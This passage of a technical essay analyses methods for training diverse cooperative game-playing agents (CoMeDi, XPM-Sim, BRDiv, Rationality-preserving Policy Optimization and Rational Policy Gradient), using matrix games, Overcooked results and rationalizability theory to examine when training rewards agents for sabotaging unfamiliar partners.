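where $J$ is the expected return, $J_M$ is the return from the stored part of mixed-play, $\alpha$ is the cross-play weight and $\beta$ is the mixed-play weight. When the blue cook now sees an unmoved plate, it may be in cross-play, where the objective rewards sabotage, or in mixed-play, where its own partner is about to take over and sabotage costs it. With $\beta$ large enough, carrying on cooking is the better policy.

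Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh tested the effect of $\beta$ on a "balance beam" of five spaces. Two players each move one or two spaces at the same time, for two turns, and score a point whenever they land together. Stepping off ends the game with a penalty. The first convention tended to break ties by moving right, so a good second convention would move left. They trained it with $\alpha=0.3$ and measured it against the first convention and two hand-written partners:

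| $\beta$ | Self-play (maximum 2) | Cross-play with first convention | Cross-play games with a step off the beam | With left-moving partner | With right-moving partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 1.128 | −0.656 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 1.272 | 0.096 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 1.384 | 0.128 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 1.232 | 0.160 |

Without mixed-play, training the second convention to score badly with the first lowered its self-play score by almost 0.4 points. Setting the mixed-play weight $\beta$ to 0.5 removed that loss and gave the best score with the left-moving partner. With $\beta$ at 1, the two conventions played perfectly together in 24 per cent of games, so the method had begun to produce copies. The right $\beta$ therefore depends on the game. Handshakes were easy to spot in this game only because players have no good reason to step off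 the beam.

### The user study

A population like this is useful only if an agent trained on it works well with people. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh recruited 25 paid participants online to play Overcooked with four agents. One agent was trained by plain self-play. The other three each learned from a population of eight conventions, maximising their own self-play return while imitating all the conventions in the population. The three populations were generated by ADAP, which rewards different behaviour, by cross-play minimisation alone ($\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0$), and by CoMeDi ($\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=1$).

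Everyone started in the Cramped Room, a small kitchen, and then moved to the Coordination Ring, where the cooks have to circle a counter without bumping into each other. In each kitchen, participants played two games alone and then two 40-second rounds with each agent, in random order, for a total of 20 games. They rated each agent on a seven-point scale after playing with it. The average scores were:

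| Agent | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| ADAP | 3.36 | 2.24 |
| Cross-play minimisation | 4.28 | 2.48 |
| CoMeDi | 4.72 | 3.68 |

CoMeDi's lead over each of the other agents was statistically significant in both kitchens. The last two rows give the most informative comparison because those agents differ only in the mixed-play term. Adding that term raised the score by 1.2 points in the ring and by less than half a point in the Cramped Room, where people can more easily adapt to a partner's habits.

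The claim that CoMeDi surpassed human performance is weaker. It rests on a comparison ($p=0.045$) with a single expert, who averaged 3.25 in the ring when playing in person with a separate group of eight people. Results with simulated partners were less consistent. Over five kitchens and two held-out partners, CoMeDi beat plain cross-play minimisation in eight of ten pairings, but in one kitchen the self-play agent scored much higher than CoMeDi with a partner trained on human data (4.52 against 2.94).

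Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh also checked which of the eight conventions people used in the ring. Of 5,000 recorded observations, 2,349 clearly matched one convention, and half of those matched the first, which came from ordinary self-play. That convention was the most common one for 20 of the 25 participants. Nobody kept to a single convention throughout, so the others were of some use, but several almost never appeared.

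A known weakness of mixed-play is its assumption that repeating a handshake lowers the players' reward. If they can flash a light without losing reward, they can identify each other again at every step, including just after a switch to self-play, and sabotage whenever the expected signal is missing. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh suggest removing such signals or penalizing their use.

### How often sabotage remains

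In *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani compared how much sabotage remains after training with different methods. They used the fixed-boundary game mentioned earlier, in which two particles have to meet at any of four checkpoints. They trained eight agents with each method, paired each agent with those trained before it, and counted every exit across the boundary as sabotage.

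XPM-Sim extends CoMeDi's mixed-play. CoMeDi switches to self-play at one random moment in each mixed game and discards everything before the switch. XPM-Sim uses a model of the environment to simulate self-play from every state reached in cross-play, so the agent practises cooperating from all of them.

On average, agents sabotaged 59 per cent of cross-play episodes under LIPO, 9 per cent under CoMeDi and 1.1 per cent under XPM-Sim. These averages include the first agent, which counts as zero because it had no earlier agent to sabotage. Leaving it out raises them to about 67, 11 and 1.3 per cent. All of CoMeDi's sabotage came from the last two agents, which sabotaged 17.5 and 57 per cent of their episodes. With only four checkpoints, the later agents may have run out of new places to meet, which would leave sabotage as the easiest way to lower cross-play scores.

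XPM-Sim's advantage comes with a lower average self-play return than CoMeDi's (21.5 compared with 30.7). The count also misses sabotage that stays inside the boundary, such as standing still.

For games without a ready-made simulator, Loo and colleagues learn one from experience and call the result XPM-WM. In Overcooked, its populations averaged 12.4 dishes in self-play and 0.4 in cross-play, a wider gap than LIPO's (9.0 and 1.3) or CoMeDi's (9.4 and 2.8). Loo and colleagues take this as evidence of diversity, but successful sabotage also produces a wide gap. In the Cramped Room, XPM-WM scored 10.2 in self-play and 0.4 in cross-play. Lauffer and colleagues argue that this kitchen leaves very little room for genuinely different strategies, and if they are right, much of the gap there comes from sabotage.

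Removing sabotage also did not clearly improve the agents trained on these populations. Loo and colleagues tested agents with held-out partners from all three methods. Agents trained on LIPO's teammates averaged 5.66 dishes, compared with 5.11 for CoMeDi's and 5.80 for XPM-WM's. Some of the held-out partners were probably saboteurs themselves, which would favour agents used to them, so these results don't contradict the user study. But they do mean that a low sabotage count in a population is not enough to predict that agents trained on it will perform better.

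### Sabotage without a handshake

ADVERSITY, CoMeDi and XPM-Sim all try to stop an agent from treating strangers differently. Lauffer and colleagues claim that this cannot solve the problem in general, because an agent can sabotage strangers without recognising them. Their example is a common-payoff game with one move per player. Player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column, and both receive the number shown:

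| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Column D is strictly dominated by C, meaning that it pays less whatever player 1 does. The natural population of two pairs is (A,C) and (B,E). Both score 1 in self-play, and the mixed pairings (A,E) and (B,C) score 0. Now replace (A,C) with (A,D). Self-play falls by 0.1, from 1 to 0.9. The mixed pairing (B,C), worth 0, becomes (B,D), worth −1. The objective changes by

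$$-0.1+w,$$

so the switch pays whenever $w$ exceeds 0.1. BRDiv's weight for two pairs is 0.67, and Lauffer and colleagues used 0.25 in their own experiments with this kind of objective.

Player 2 moves without having seen anything, so it can't use a handshake to identify its partner, and it plays D with everyone, its own partner included. ADVERSITY has no misleading history to reinterpret, and XPM-Sim has no later state from which to simulate. Lauffer and colleagues are right that concealment doesn't help here, since the partner's identity is already hidden. The example also shows that training can still reward sabotage when handshakes are impossible, contrary to Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, who write that games with unseen partner actions need no mixed-play because they rule out handshakes.

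Mixed-play could still help in another way, by putting more weight on self-play. As written, CoMeDi's procedure doesn't do even that in a one-step game. The switching time can only be 1, so the single move falls in the mixed phase, and the procedure stores nothing. Suppose instead that the switch could come before the first move. The stored part would then be an ordinary self-play game, $J_M$ would equal $J(\pi_n,\pi_n)$, and the loss would become

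$$-(1+\beta)J(\pi_n,\pi_n)+\alpha J(\pi_n,\pi^*).$$

If each mixed pairing is counted in full, D is now advantageous when $\alpha>0.1(1+\beta)$. If cross-play is the average of the two mixed pairings, the condition is $\alpha>0.2(1+\beta)$. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh suggest $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=1$ as reasonable defaults. The threshold for $\alpha$ is then 0.2 or 0.4, so sabotage is advantageous either way. A large enough $\beta$ would prevent it, but in this game raising $\beta$ has the same effect as lowering $\alpha$.

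A smaller $\alpha$ can make CoMeDi miss new conventions in other games. In Weighted Cooperative Reaching, suppose CoMeDi already has conventions for corners A and B. Another copy of A would have a self-play return of 10 and a highest cross-play return of 10, while corner C would have 8 and 6. Ignoring mixed-play, CoMeDi prefers C only if $\alpha$ is above 0.5, but D becomes worthwhile in the matrix game at 0.2. The same weight applies whether a policy gives up some return to learn a different convention or to hurt unfamiliar partners.

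CoMeDi's training order can prevent sabotage, a defence that Lauffer and colleagues' account leaves out. If CoMeDi learns (A,C) first, it freezes that convention, and the best second convention is (B,E), with no sabotage at any $\alpha$. D becomes attractive only if (B,E) comes first. From evenly random play, A earns 0.63 on average and B earns 0, so ordinary self-play should usually find (A,C) first, but that is a lucky result of these payoffs.

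L-BRDiv also avoids the trap, for a better reason. The pairs (A,C) and (B,E) satisfy all its constraints with slack, so lowering cross-play further gains nothing. Its objective is then total self-play, which is 2 for these pairs and 1.9 with D. BRDiv goes wrong because its objective keeps rewarding lower cross-play after the pairs are already incompatible. L-BRDiv avoids this only while the game has enough incompatible conventions to fill the population. When there are too few, the constraints can be satisfied only by poorer play, if at all, and D would again be useful. Requiring each policy to be a best response to some partner would exclude D at any weight and any population size, since C always scores higher.

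## The rule that an adversary must be a best response to some partner

In 2025, Lauffer and colleagues presented Rationality-preserving Policy Optimization (RPO) at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. RPO turns this requirement into a general constraint on training that works with any objective, including those that reward one agent for another's losses. The constraint leaves the objective unchanged and narrows the set of allowed policies.

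### The definition

In a game with $m$ agents, let $O_i$ be the training objective for agent $i$, and let $\Pi_{-i}$ be the set of all policies that the other agents could follow. RPO solves

$$\max_{\pi_i}O_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\exists\,\pi'_{-i}\in\Pi_{-i}:\;\pi_i\in\mathrm{BR}_i(\pi'_{-i}).$$

The best response $\mathrm{BR}_i$ uses agent $i$'s reward in the underlying game, whatever $O_i$ is. An adversary can therefore have a thoroughly hostile objective, as long as its policy would earn the highest possible reward with some partner.

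With two players, the admissible adversaries are all the best responses to all the policies that player 1 might follow:

$$R=\bigcup_{\pi'}\mathrm{BR}_2(\pi').$$

Adversarial training under RPO then maximises $W_R(\pi)$, the trained agent's worst-case return over this class. The trained agent needs no constraint because it already maximises its own reward.

The policy $\pi'$ is hypothetical, and the trained agent may never come close to it in training. The adversary can do damage because the trained agent differs from the partner the adversary is suited to. *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (Bernheim, 1984) discusses an example from the economist Thomas Schelling in which two people must meet in New York without having agreed on a place. Natives tend to go to Grand Central Station and tourists to the Empire State Building. A native who expects a native will miss a tourist who expects a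 tourist, although each has chosen well for the partner they expected. RPO is meant to allow adversaries like this tourist, whose choice is best for some partner, and to exclude ones like a visitor who never leaves the hotel.

### A cooperative game with a sabotaging action

Lauffer and colleagues illustrate the rule with the matrix game mentioned earlier, in which one action costs both players a point. The trained agent picks the row, the adversary picks the column, and both receive the number shown:

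| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An unrestricted adversary always plays E, which leaves the trained agent with −1 and nothing to learn.

To find the admissible adversaries, suppose a hypothetical partner plays A with probability $p$. Then C earns $p$, D earns $1-p$ and E earns −1. C is a best response when $p$ is at least one half, and D is a best response when $p$ is at most one half. When $p$ is exactly one half, every mixture of C and D is also a best response. E is never a best response.

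If the trained agent always plays A, the harshest admissible adversary plays D, which would be the right choice with a partner who plays B. The trained agent now gets 0 and can do better by playing B more often. When it plays A with probability $p$, its worst case is

$$W_R(\pi)=\min(p,\,1-p),$$

which is highest at $p=\tfrac12$. By mixing A and B equally, the agent is sure of 0.5 with every admissible partner. This is also the only equilibrium of the constrained problem.

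The equilibrium requires the adversary to mix C and D equally as well. It may do so here, because that mixture is a best response to an equal mixture of A and B. A small change to the game removes this possibility:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 |
| **B** | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

C is a best response to a partner who plays A at least eight times in nine, and D to one who plays B that often. An equal mixture of the two earns 0.45 with any partner, while E earns 0.8, so the mixture is inadmissible although both of its parts are admissible. (Bernheim describes the same asymmetry: every action in a rationalizable mixture is itself rationalizable, but a mixture must consist of actions that are all best with the same beliefs.)

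The altered game has no equilibrium under RPO. The trained agent can get at least 0.8 against any fixed admissible adversary, but some admissible adversary can hold any fixed policy of the trained agent to 0.45 or less. A single adversary and a single trained agent would therefore keep changing policies in response to each other without converging. Drawing the adversary at random from a population would solve this, because the random draw gives the adversary a mixed strategy.

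### Why the rule amounts to a test for dominance

Game theorists studied this kind of condition long before anyone applied it to learning agents. Bernheim (1984) and Pearce (1984), the latter in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently asked what follows from the players' rationality and information alone, without assuming equilibrium. Both called the answer rationalizability. Their theory also covers cooperative games, since Bernheim's term "opponent" includes players whose interests coincide.

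The first requirement of rational play is that a player choose a best response to some belief about the others. In a two-player game, this belief works like a mixed policy because it gives a probability to each thing the other player might do. RPO applies this requirement to the adversary, which must be a best response to some partner policy.

A policy $\sigma'$ strictly dominates $\sigma$ if it earns its player more whatever the other player does:

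$$U_2(\pi',\sigma')>U_2(\pi',\sigma)\quad\text{for every }\pi'.$$

In a finite two-player game where players can randomize over whole plans, a policy is a best response to some partner policy exactly when no other policy strictly dominates it. Bernheim notes this equivalence.

One half of the proof is immediate. If $\sigma'$ earns more than $\sigma$ with every partner, $\sigma$ is a best response to none of them. For the other half, suppose $\sigma$ is not a best response to anything. Then for each partner policy there is some alternative that earns more, so

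$$\min_{\pi'}\max_{\sigma'}\left[U_2(\pi',\sigma')-U_2(\pi',\sigma)\right]>0.$$

Now treat the bracket as the payoff in a new zero-sum game, where player 2 chooses $\sigma'$ to raise it and player 1 chooses $\pi'$ to lower it. By the minimax theorem, the order of choice makes no difference:

$$\max_{\sigma'}\min_{\pi'}\left[U_2(\pi',\sigma')-U_2(\pi',\sigma)\right]>0.$$

So there is a single $\sigma'$ that beats $\sigma$ with every partner, and it strictly dominates $\sigma$.

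Sometimes only a mixture dominates a policy. Suppose Lauffer and colleagues' first matrix had an extra column, M, that scored 0.4 with either row. C scores less than M if the partner plays B, and D scores less if the partner plays A, so neither dominates M alone. But an equal mixture of C and D averages 0.5 with either row, so M is inadmissible. RPO therefore excludes some cautious partners as well as the saboteurs.

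### Three players, and players without memory

With three or more players, the best-response test can be stricter than the dominance test. Bernheim assumes that the players choose independently, so a player may not believe that the other two act on a shared signal. In the following example, two teammates each go to the left or right side of a workshop, and a third player chooses among four jobs:

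| Job | Both go left | Both go right | They split up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the left side | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Serve the right side | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Move between sides | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Work alone | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the teammates toss one coin and both follow it, moving between sides earns 5, serving a fixed side earns 4, and working alone earns 3. Moving between sides is the best response to these teammates, so nothing strictly dominates it.

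If the teammates choose independently, moving between sides is never the third player's best job. It beats working alone only if the teammates end up on the same side more than 60 per cent of the time. That can happen only if both strongly prefer the same side, and then the third player does better by serving that side. Whether RPO admits a third player who moves between sides therefore depends on whether $\Pi_{-i}$ includes teammates with a shared signal. Lauffer and colleagues discuss only the two-player case, where this question doesn't arise.

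Memory raises a similar problem even with two players. Lauffer and colleagues define RPO for policies that choose each action from the current observation alone. If a single teammate moves twice and observes the same thing each time, "both go left" becomes "goes left twice". Moving between sides is the best job when the teammate picks a side at the start and keeps to it. But a teammate without memory chooses independently each time with the same probabilities, which is the independent case again. Moving between sides is therefore not a best response to any teammate without memory, although nothing strictly dominates it.

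A lack of memory can also make the test more lenient. The adversary is compared only with other policies in its class, so it can count as a best response even if a policy with memory would earn more. Lauffer and colleagues write that their methods also work with policies that have memory, but adding memory changes which adversaries are admissible. One half of the equivalence holds in every version: an adversary whose policy is strictly dominated by a permitted policy is not a best response to anything.

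### Testing the partner as well

Full rationalizability goes further than RPO because it also restricts the beliefs that can justify a choice. A player who knows that the others are rational cannot expect them to do something that no belief would justify. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Rationalizability* works through a game where a mixture dominates one of player 1's strategies. Either of player 2's strategies can be a best response, but once she thinks player 1 is rational, she can no longer expect him to play the dominated strategy. Applying the test again may then remove some of her strategies, which may in turn remove more of his.

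Bernheim gives an example in which each player has four strategies. Player A's fourth strategy is worth playing only if player B might play B's fourth, which is not a best response to any belief about A. RPO would admit A's fourth strategy because it requires only that the strategy be a best response to some partner policy. Repeating the test would eliminate B's fourth strategy and then A's.

The difference can be enough to make the constraint useless. Add a disastrous row Z to the first cooperative game:

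| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **Z** | −3 | −3 | −2 |

E is the best response to Z, so RPO admits it, and the adversary can again hold the trained agent to −1. No sensible agent would play Z, since A has a higher payoff in every column. Iterating the test removes Z first. E is then no longer a best response to any remaining partner, so the next round removes it.

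In a longer game, a policy like Z might be a cook who ruins every dish unless the other cook stands in the corner. Standing in the corner is a best response to that cook. Hypothetical partners that can watch the adversary and punish it for being useful can therefore make some very strange behaviour a best response.

There is still a case for stopping after one round. Iteration assumes that the real partner knows the trained agent is rational, then that the partner knows the agent knows the partner is rational, and so on. A new partner may be wrong about the agent. Bernheim himself thinks people are unlikely to check their beliefs through many levels in practice. Each round also removes partners from the class, so $W_R$ cannot fall, but the guarantee covers fewer partners. The game with Z shows what can go wrong with one round, but not that more rounds are always better.

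### The price of excluding saboteurs

In the first cooperative game, excluding E costs the trained agent nothing, because it couldn't have defended itself against E anyway. Lauffer and colleagues don't consider what happens when it could. Suppose the agent also has a safe row S:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **S** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

C still pays more than E in every row, so E remains inadmissible. If the agent plays S with probability $s$ and divides the rest equally between A and B, it earns

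$$0.5-0.1s\ \text{ with C or D},\qquad -1+1.3s\ \text{ with E}.$$

Constrained training considers only C and D and therefore sets $s=0$. Minimax training considers all three columns, and since the return with E is the lowest at every $s$, it sets $s=1$. The results are:

| Training | Policy | Worst return with C or D | Return with E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | A and B equally | 0.5 | −1 |
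| Minimax | S | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The constrained policy earns 0.1 more than the safe policy with rational partners and 1.3 less with a saboteur. If a fraction $q$ of partners play E and the rest play C or D, the constrained policy earns $0.5-1.5q$ on average and the safe policy earns $0.4-0.1q$. The safe policy is better once $q$ exceeds 1/14, or about 7 per cent.

A partner may play E without malice because it is faulty, pursuing another reward, or still learning. For a similar reason, Rahman, Cui and Stone argue against ruling out self-sabotaging teammates.

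The constraint also treats small shortfalls in the same way as sabotage. Lauffer and colleagues include a second cooperative game in their paper:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

Here E always yields a payoff of 1 and strictly dominates the other two columns. An unrestricted adversary alternates between C and D to lower the trained agent's return, while the constrained adversary always plays E. Lauffer and colleagues present this as the right result, because neither C nor D is rational.

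But a partner who plays C alongside A loses only a tenth of a point by doing so. The rule still excludes this partner, because it excludes a policy whenever a better one exists, however small the difference. The agent therefore never trains with such a partner, and because it earns 1 with E whatever it does, it has no reason to prefer A or B. It may end up always playing A, which earns 0 with a partner who plays D. An equal mixture of A and B would have earned 0.45 with a partner who plays either C or D.

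### When sabotage costs nothing

A policy is a best response to a partner if no other policy does better with that partner. If every policy does equally well with some partner, then even a policy of sabotage is a best response to that partner and satisfies the rule. Lauffer and colleagues do not discuss this loophole, but it follows from their definition.

If the last entry in row S rises from 0.3 to 0.4, S returns 0.4 in every column. C, D, E and every mixture of them are then best responses to a partner who plays S, so the constraint excludes nothing and constrained training becomes minimax training. The trained agent switches from mixing A and B to always playing S, and its worst return with C or D falls from 0.5 to 0.4. At 0.399 the constraint would still exclude E, so an increase of 0.001 is enough to cause this switch.

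This version at least leaves the agent with a good answer to E. The outcome is worse if the row that opens the loophole is useless. In place of S, add to the original game a row Q, for "quit", that pays −1 in every column:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **Q** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Every column is a best response to Q, so the rule allows the adversary to play E. The trained agent then gets −1 whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn. Lauffer and colleagues' example works because only the adversary can quit.

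The general condition is short. If there is some policy $\pi_0$ and a constant $c$ such that

$$U_2(\pi_0,\sigma)=c\quad\text{for every }\sigma,$$

then $\mathrm{BR}_2(\pi_0)=\Pi$, where $\Pi$ is the set of all the adversary's policies. It follows that $R=\Pi$ and $W_R(\pi)=W_\Pi(\pi)$ for every trained agent. As in zero-sum games, the constraint leaves the worst case unchanged, but here nothing prevents the adversary from sabotaging the task.

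Many cooperative tasks meet this condition. In Forced Coordination, an Overcooked kitchen where the cooks must pass ingredients to each other, neither can deliver a dish alone. If one cook stands idle, the other earns 0 whatever it does, so refusing the onions and standing still are both best responses. In the New York example, staying in the hotel is also a best response if the other person isn't coming.

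In a kitchen where each cook can work alone, an idle partner leaves the other cook free to earn something, so obstructing the kitchen isn't a best response to idleness. It may still be a best response to obstruction. Lauffer and colleagues report that agents trained by earlier methods sabotage the Cramped Room by standing in front of the plate dispenser, which keeps their partner from finishing dishes. If a partner could do this so thoroughly that nobody ever delivered anything, every policy would earn 0 with that partner, and standing in the way would be one best response among many. In any game where either player can hold the shared return at the same fixed level, doing so is a best response to a partner who does the same, so the rule allows it.

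Repeating the test doesn't eliminate two saboteurs of this kind, because they are in equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing its policy alone. In the game with row Q, E and Q are best responses to each other, so both pass every round.

The definition allows such a partner, but whether training finds one depends on how the learning algorithm searches. If an algorithm avoids sabotage in a kitchen that needs two cooks, some feature of the algorithm other than the stated constraint prevents it.

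### Requiring a partner who tries everything

Game theorists call the underlying problem weak dominance. One policy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. When every payoff in row S is 0.4, C weakly dominates E because the two tie against S and C does better against A and B. The best-response test excludes only strictly dominated policies, so a rationalizable strategy can still be weakly dominated, as Asheim and Dufwenberg point out.

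Bernheim finds this troubling too and credits the economist Mark Machina with an example. Two players each name a positive integer. The lower number wins 1 from the higher, and equal numbers draw. The only sensible choice is 1, yet 50 is a best response to an opponent who names 51. Bernheim does not regard such a choice as strictly irrational, since a player who is certain that the other will name a larger number loses nothing by it, but he thinks that certainty is implausible.

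A natural repair is to require a best response to a fully mixed partner policy, one that gives every action some positive probability. If $\sigma'$ weakly dominates $\sigma$, it now earns strictly more, because the partner sometimes takes the actions that separate them. Suppose the partner plays S with probability $1-2\epsilon$ and A and B with probability $\epsilon$ each. The returns from C and E differ by

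$$U_2(\pi',C)-U_2(\pi',E)=\epsilon(1+1)+\epsilon(0+1)=3\epsilon,$$

so E is no longer a best response. The repair excludes E from the game with Q for the same reason. In a kitchen that needs two cooks, it replaces the idle partner with one who occasionally helps, and ignoring that help costs something.

The repair works in these small games but has several drawbacks. One is that sabotage can reduce the expected return by too little to affect a learner. Suppose a dish requires ten particular moves from a nearly idle cook, who makes each at the right moment with probability 0.01. The cook succeeds on average once in $10^{20}$ attempts. Obstructing this cook is not a best response, but no learner working from sampled games would detect the loss.

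Researchers could set a minimum probability for every action to keep the loss visible, but too high a minimum excludes partners worth preparing for. In the earlier game where E's payoff is 0.8, C is a best response only to a partner who plays A with probability at least 8/9. A minimum probability above 1/9 for each row would rule out C and D and leave E as the only admissible column.

Full mixing also fails to exclude E in the game with row Z, the disastrous option that makes E worth playing. A partner who plays Z 90% of the time and A and B 5% each is fully mixed. With this partner, C and D each earn −2.65 and E earns −1.9, so E remains admissible. Iteration does exclude E in this game, but not in the game with Q, where full mixing does.

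Bernheim proposes a refinement that combines the two. He requires every player to give each action at least a small probability, applies full rationalizability to the resulting game, and then lets the minimum shrink to zero. In the games with S, Q and Z, his refinement excludes E. He justifies it by treating perfect rationality as the limit of behavior as mistakes become rarer. A training algorithm cannot go to the limit, so it would still need a fixed minimum probability.

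In games with several steps, a fully mixed partner would also expose some behaviour that an ordinary best response can hide in states its partner never visits. But wherever the repair excludes E, it also removes the protection against E that the loophole had given the agent. If S yields 0.4 in every column, the agent trained under the repaired constraint again mixes A and B, which earns 0.5 with rational partners and −1 with a saboteur.

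### Mixed-motive games

When the players' interests overlap only in part, hurting the other player can be a sound choice or a self-defeating one. The constraint separates these cases well in one of Lauffer and colleagues' examples. The first number in each cell is the trained agent's reward and the second is the adversary's:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | −1, −1 |

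An unrestricted adversary plays E, which makes both players lose a point. The constraint excludes E, because C earns the adversary more in either row. If the trained agent plays A with probability $p$, its expected payoff is $1+2p$ against C and $2-2p$ against D. Its worst case is highest at $p=\tfrac14$, where both equal 1.5. In equilibrium, the adversary mixes C and D equally, which is a best response to a partner who plays A half the time. The trained agent plays A only a quarter of the time, but RPO doesn't require that partner to match the trained agent.

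In the game of chicken, the constraint makes no difference. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Lauffer and colleagues use these payoffs:

| | C (swerve) | D (keep going) |
|---|---|---|
| **A (swerve)** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **B (keep going)** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The adversary does the most harm by keeping going, whichever row the trained agent picks. Keeping going is also a best response to any driver who swerves at least nine times in ten, so RPO allows it. Constrained and minimax training both produce an adversary that always keeps going and a trained agent that always swerves and gets a return of −1.

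RPO allows the adversary to act in ways that hurt itself. If the trained agent keeps going, the adversary may also keep going and take the −10, because its policy would be a best response to a driver who swerves. If the adversary instead had to best-respond to the trained agent's actual policy, it would have to swerve for an agent that always keeps going, and the agent would get 1. RPO doesn't require this, so the adversary can act like someone who has badly misjudged the other driver, and a robust agent may well need to cope with such a person.

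The agent's caution lowers its reward with milder partners. If the other driver swerves, the agent gets 0 by swerving too, but would have got 1 by going straight. A driver who swerves is also admissible, since swerving is the best response to someone who never swerves, but training for the worst case gives the agent no reason to take advantage of such a driver.

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, defection strictly dominates cooperation. The constraint instead excludes any partner who cooperates even occasionally, so the agent trains only with defectors.

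## How Rational Policy Gradient enforces the rule

The best-response constraint is hard to write into a training objective because checking it means searching over every partner the adversary might have. Lauffer and colleagues' algorithm, Rational Policy Gradient (RPG), avoids this search by training the adversary with a policy called the manipulator, which takes the trained agent's place in a separate copy of the game. The adversary learns only to maximize its reward with the manipulator. The manipulator learns to play so that the resulting adversary does as badly as possible with the trained agent.

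With $\mu$ for the manipulator's policy, the two objectives are

$$\text{adversary: }\max_\sigma U_2(\mu,\sigma),\qquad\text{manipulator: }\min_\mu U_1(\pi,\sigma).$$

The manipulator never plays with the trained agent, so it can lower $U_1(\pi,\sigma)$ only by changing what the adversary learns. Suppose the agents are drivers who meet on a narrow road, and the trained agent always keeps right. A manipulator that keeps left teaches the adversary to keep left too. The adversary then passes the manipulator safely but crashes into the trained agent.

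If the adversary gets the highest possible reward with the manipulator, it is a best response to $\mu$ and so satisfies the constraint. The trained agent has no constraint, so it needs no manipulator. Lauffer and colleagues call the agents that play the original game "base agents", and they discard the manipulators after training.

### Opponent shaping

The manipulator's side of this arrangement relies on opponent shaping, in which one agent chooses its behaviour for its effect on another agent's learning. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the idea with an algorithm known as LOLA. An ordinary learner treats the other player as fixed. A LOLA agent with parameters $\theta_1$ assumes that its opponent, with parameters $\theta_2$, is about to take one gradient step towards a higher return:

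$$\Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}U_2(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

It then maximises its own return after that step, which for small steps is approximately

$$U_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)\approx U_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)+(\Delta\theta_2)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_2}U_1(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

Because $\Delta\theta_2$ depends on $\theta_1$, the LOLA agent can adjust its policy so that the opponent's next update benefits the LOLA agent. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners usually end up defecting, whereas two LOLA agents learn something close to tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's last move. Retaliating makes defection unprofitable for the other player, who therefore learns to cooperate.

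*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) shows that the gradient of a shaping agent's return has two parts. In *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026), the direct term is the effect of the agent's own play on its return, and the shaping term is the effect that passes through the opponent's learning. A manipulator has no direct term, because it takes no part in the game that its objective measures. Let $\varphi$ be the adversary's parameters, $\psi$ the manipulator's, and $\varphi'=\varphi+\alpha\nabla_\varphi U_2(\psi,\varphi)$ the adversary's parameters after one step of size $\alpha$. The manipulator's gradient is then

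$$\nabla_\psi U_1(\pi,\varphi')=\left(\frac{\partial\varphi'}{\partial\psi}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\varphi'}U_1(\pi,\varphi').$$

The first factor is how the manipulator's play affects the adversary's update, and the second is how that update affects the trained agent.

RPG also avoids one of LOLA's weaknesses. LOLA assumes that its opponent is an ordinary learner, and *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is wrong when, for example, the opponent is another LOLA agent. In RPG, the researchers write the adversary's learning rule, so the manipulator can predict the adversary's next step fairly well.

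### One round of training

A single round of RPG runs as follows:

1. Copy the parameters of all the base agents.
2. Play each copied adversary with its manipulator and move its parameters one gradient step towards a higher reward. Do this $N$ times, where $N$ is the lookahead.
3. Play the updated copies with each other in the original game and measure the adversarial objective.
4. Update each manipulator by differentiating this objective back through the $N$ steps.
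5. Discard the copies and take one real gradient step with the original base agents. Each adversary again trains with its manipulator, which now has its new parameters.

The copies let the manipulator test the effect of its play before the adversary learns anything permanently. In the real update, the adversary's loss contains no reward for hurting the trained agent.

Step 4 is awkward because the algorithm estimates returns from sampled games. A standard policy-gradient loss multiplies each reward by the logarithm of the probability of the action taken, $r\log\sigma_\varphi(a)$. Differentiating this loss with respect to $\varphi$ gives the right update for the adversary. But the manipulator's parameters $\psi$ don't appear in the loss. They influenced which games were sampled, and the loss treats the resulting rewards as constants. Differentiating the update with respect to $\psi$ therefore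 gives zero, even though the manipulator influenced it.

In a game with one move each, the correct second derivative is

$$\mathbb E\left[r_2\;\nabla_\psi\log\mu_\psi(a_1)\;\nabla_\varphi\log\sigma_\varphi(a_2)^{\top}\right],$$

where $r_2$ is the adversary's reward. Each sampled reward is multiplied by a term for the manipulator's action $a_1$ and a term for the adversary's action $a_2$. Foerster and colleagues derive the version for longer games.

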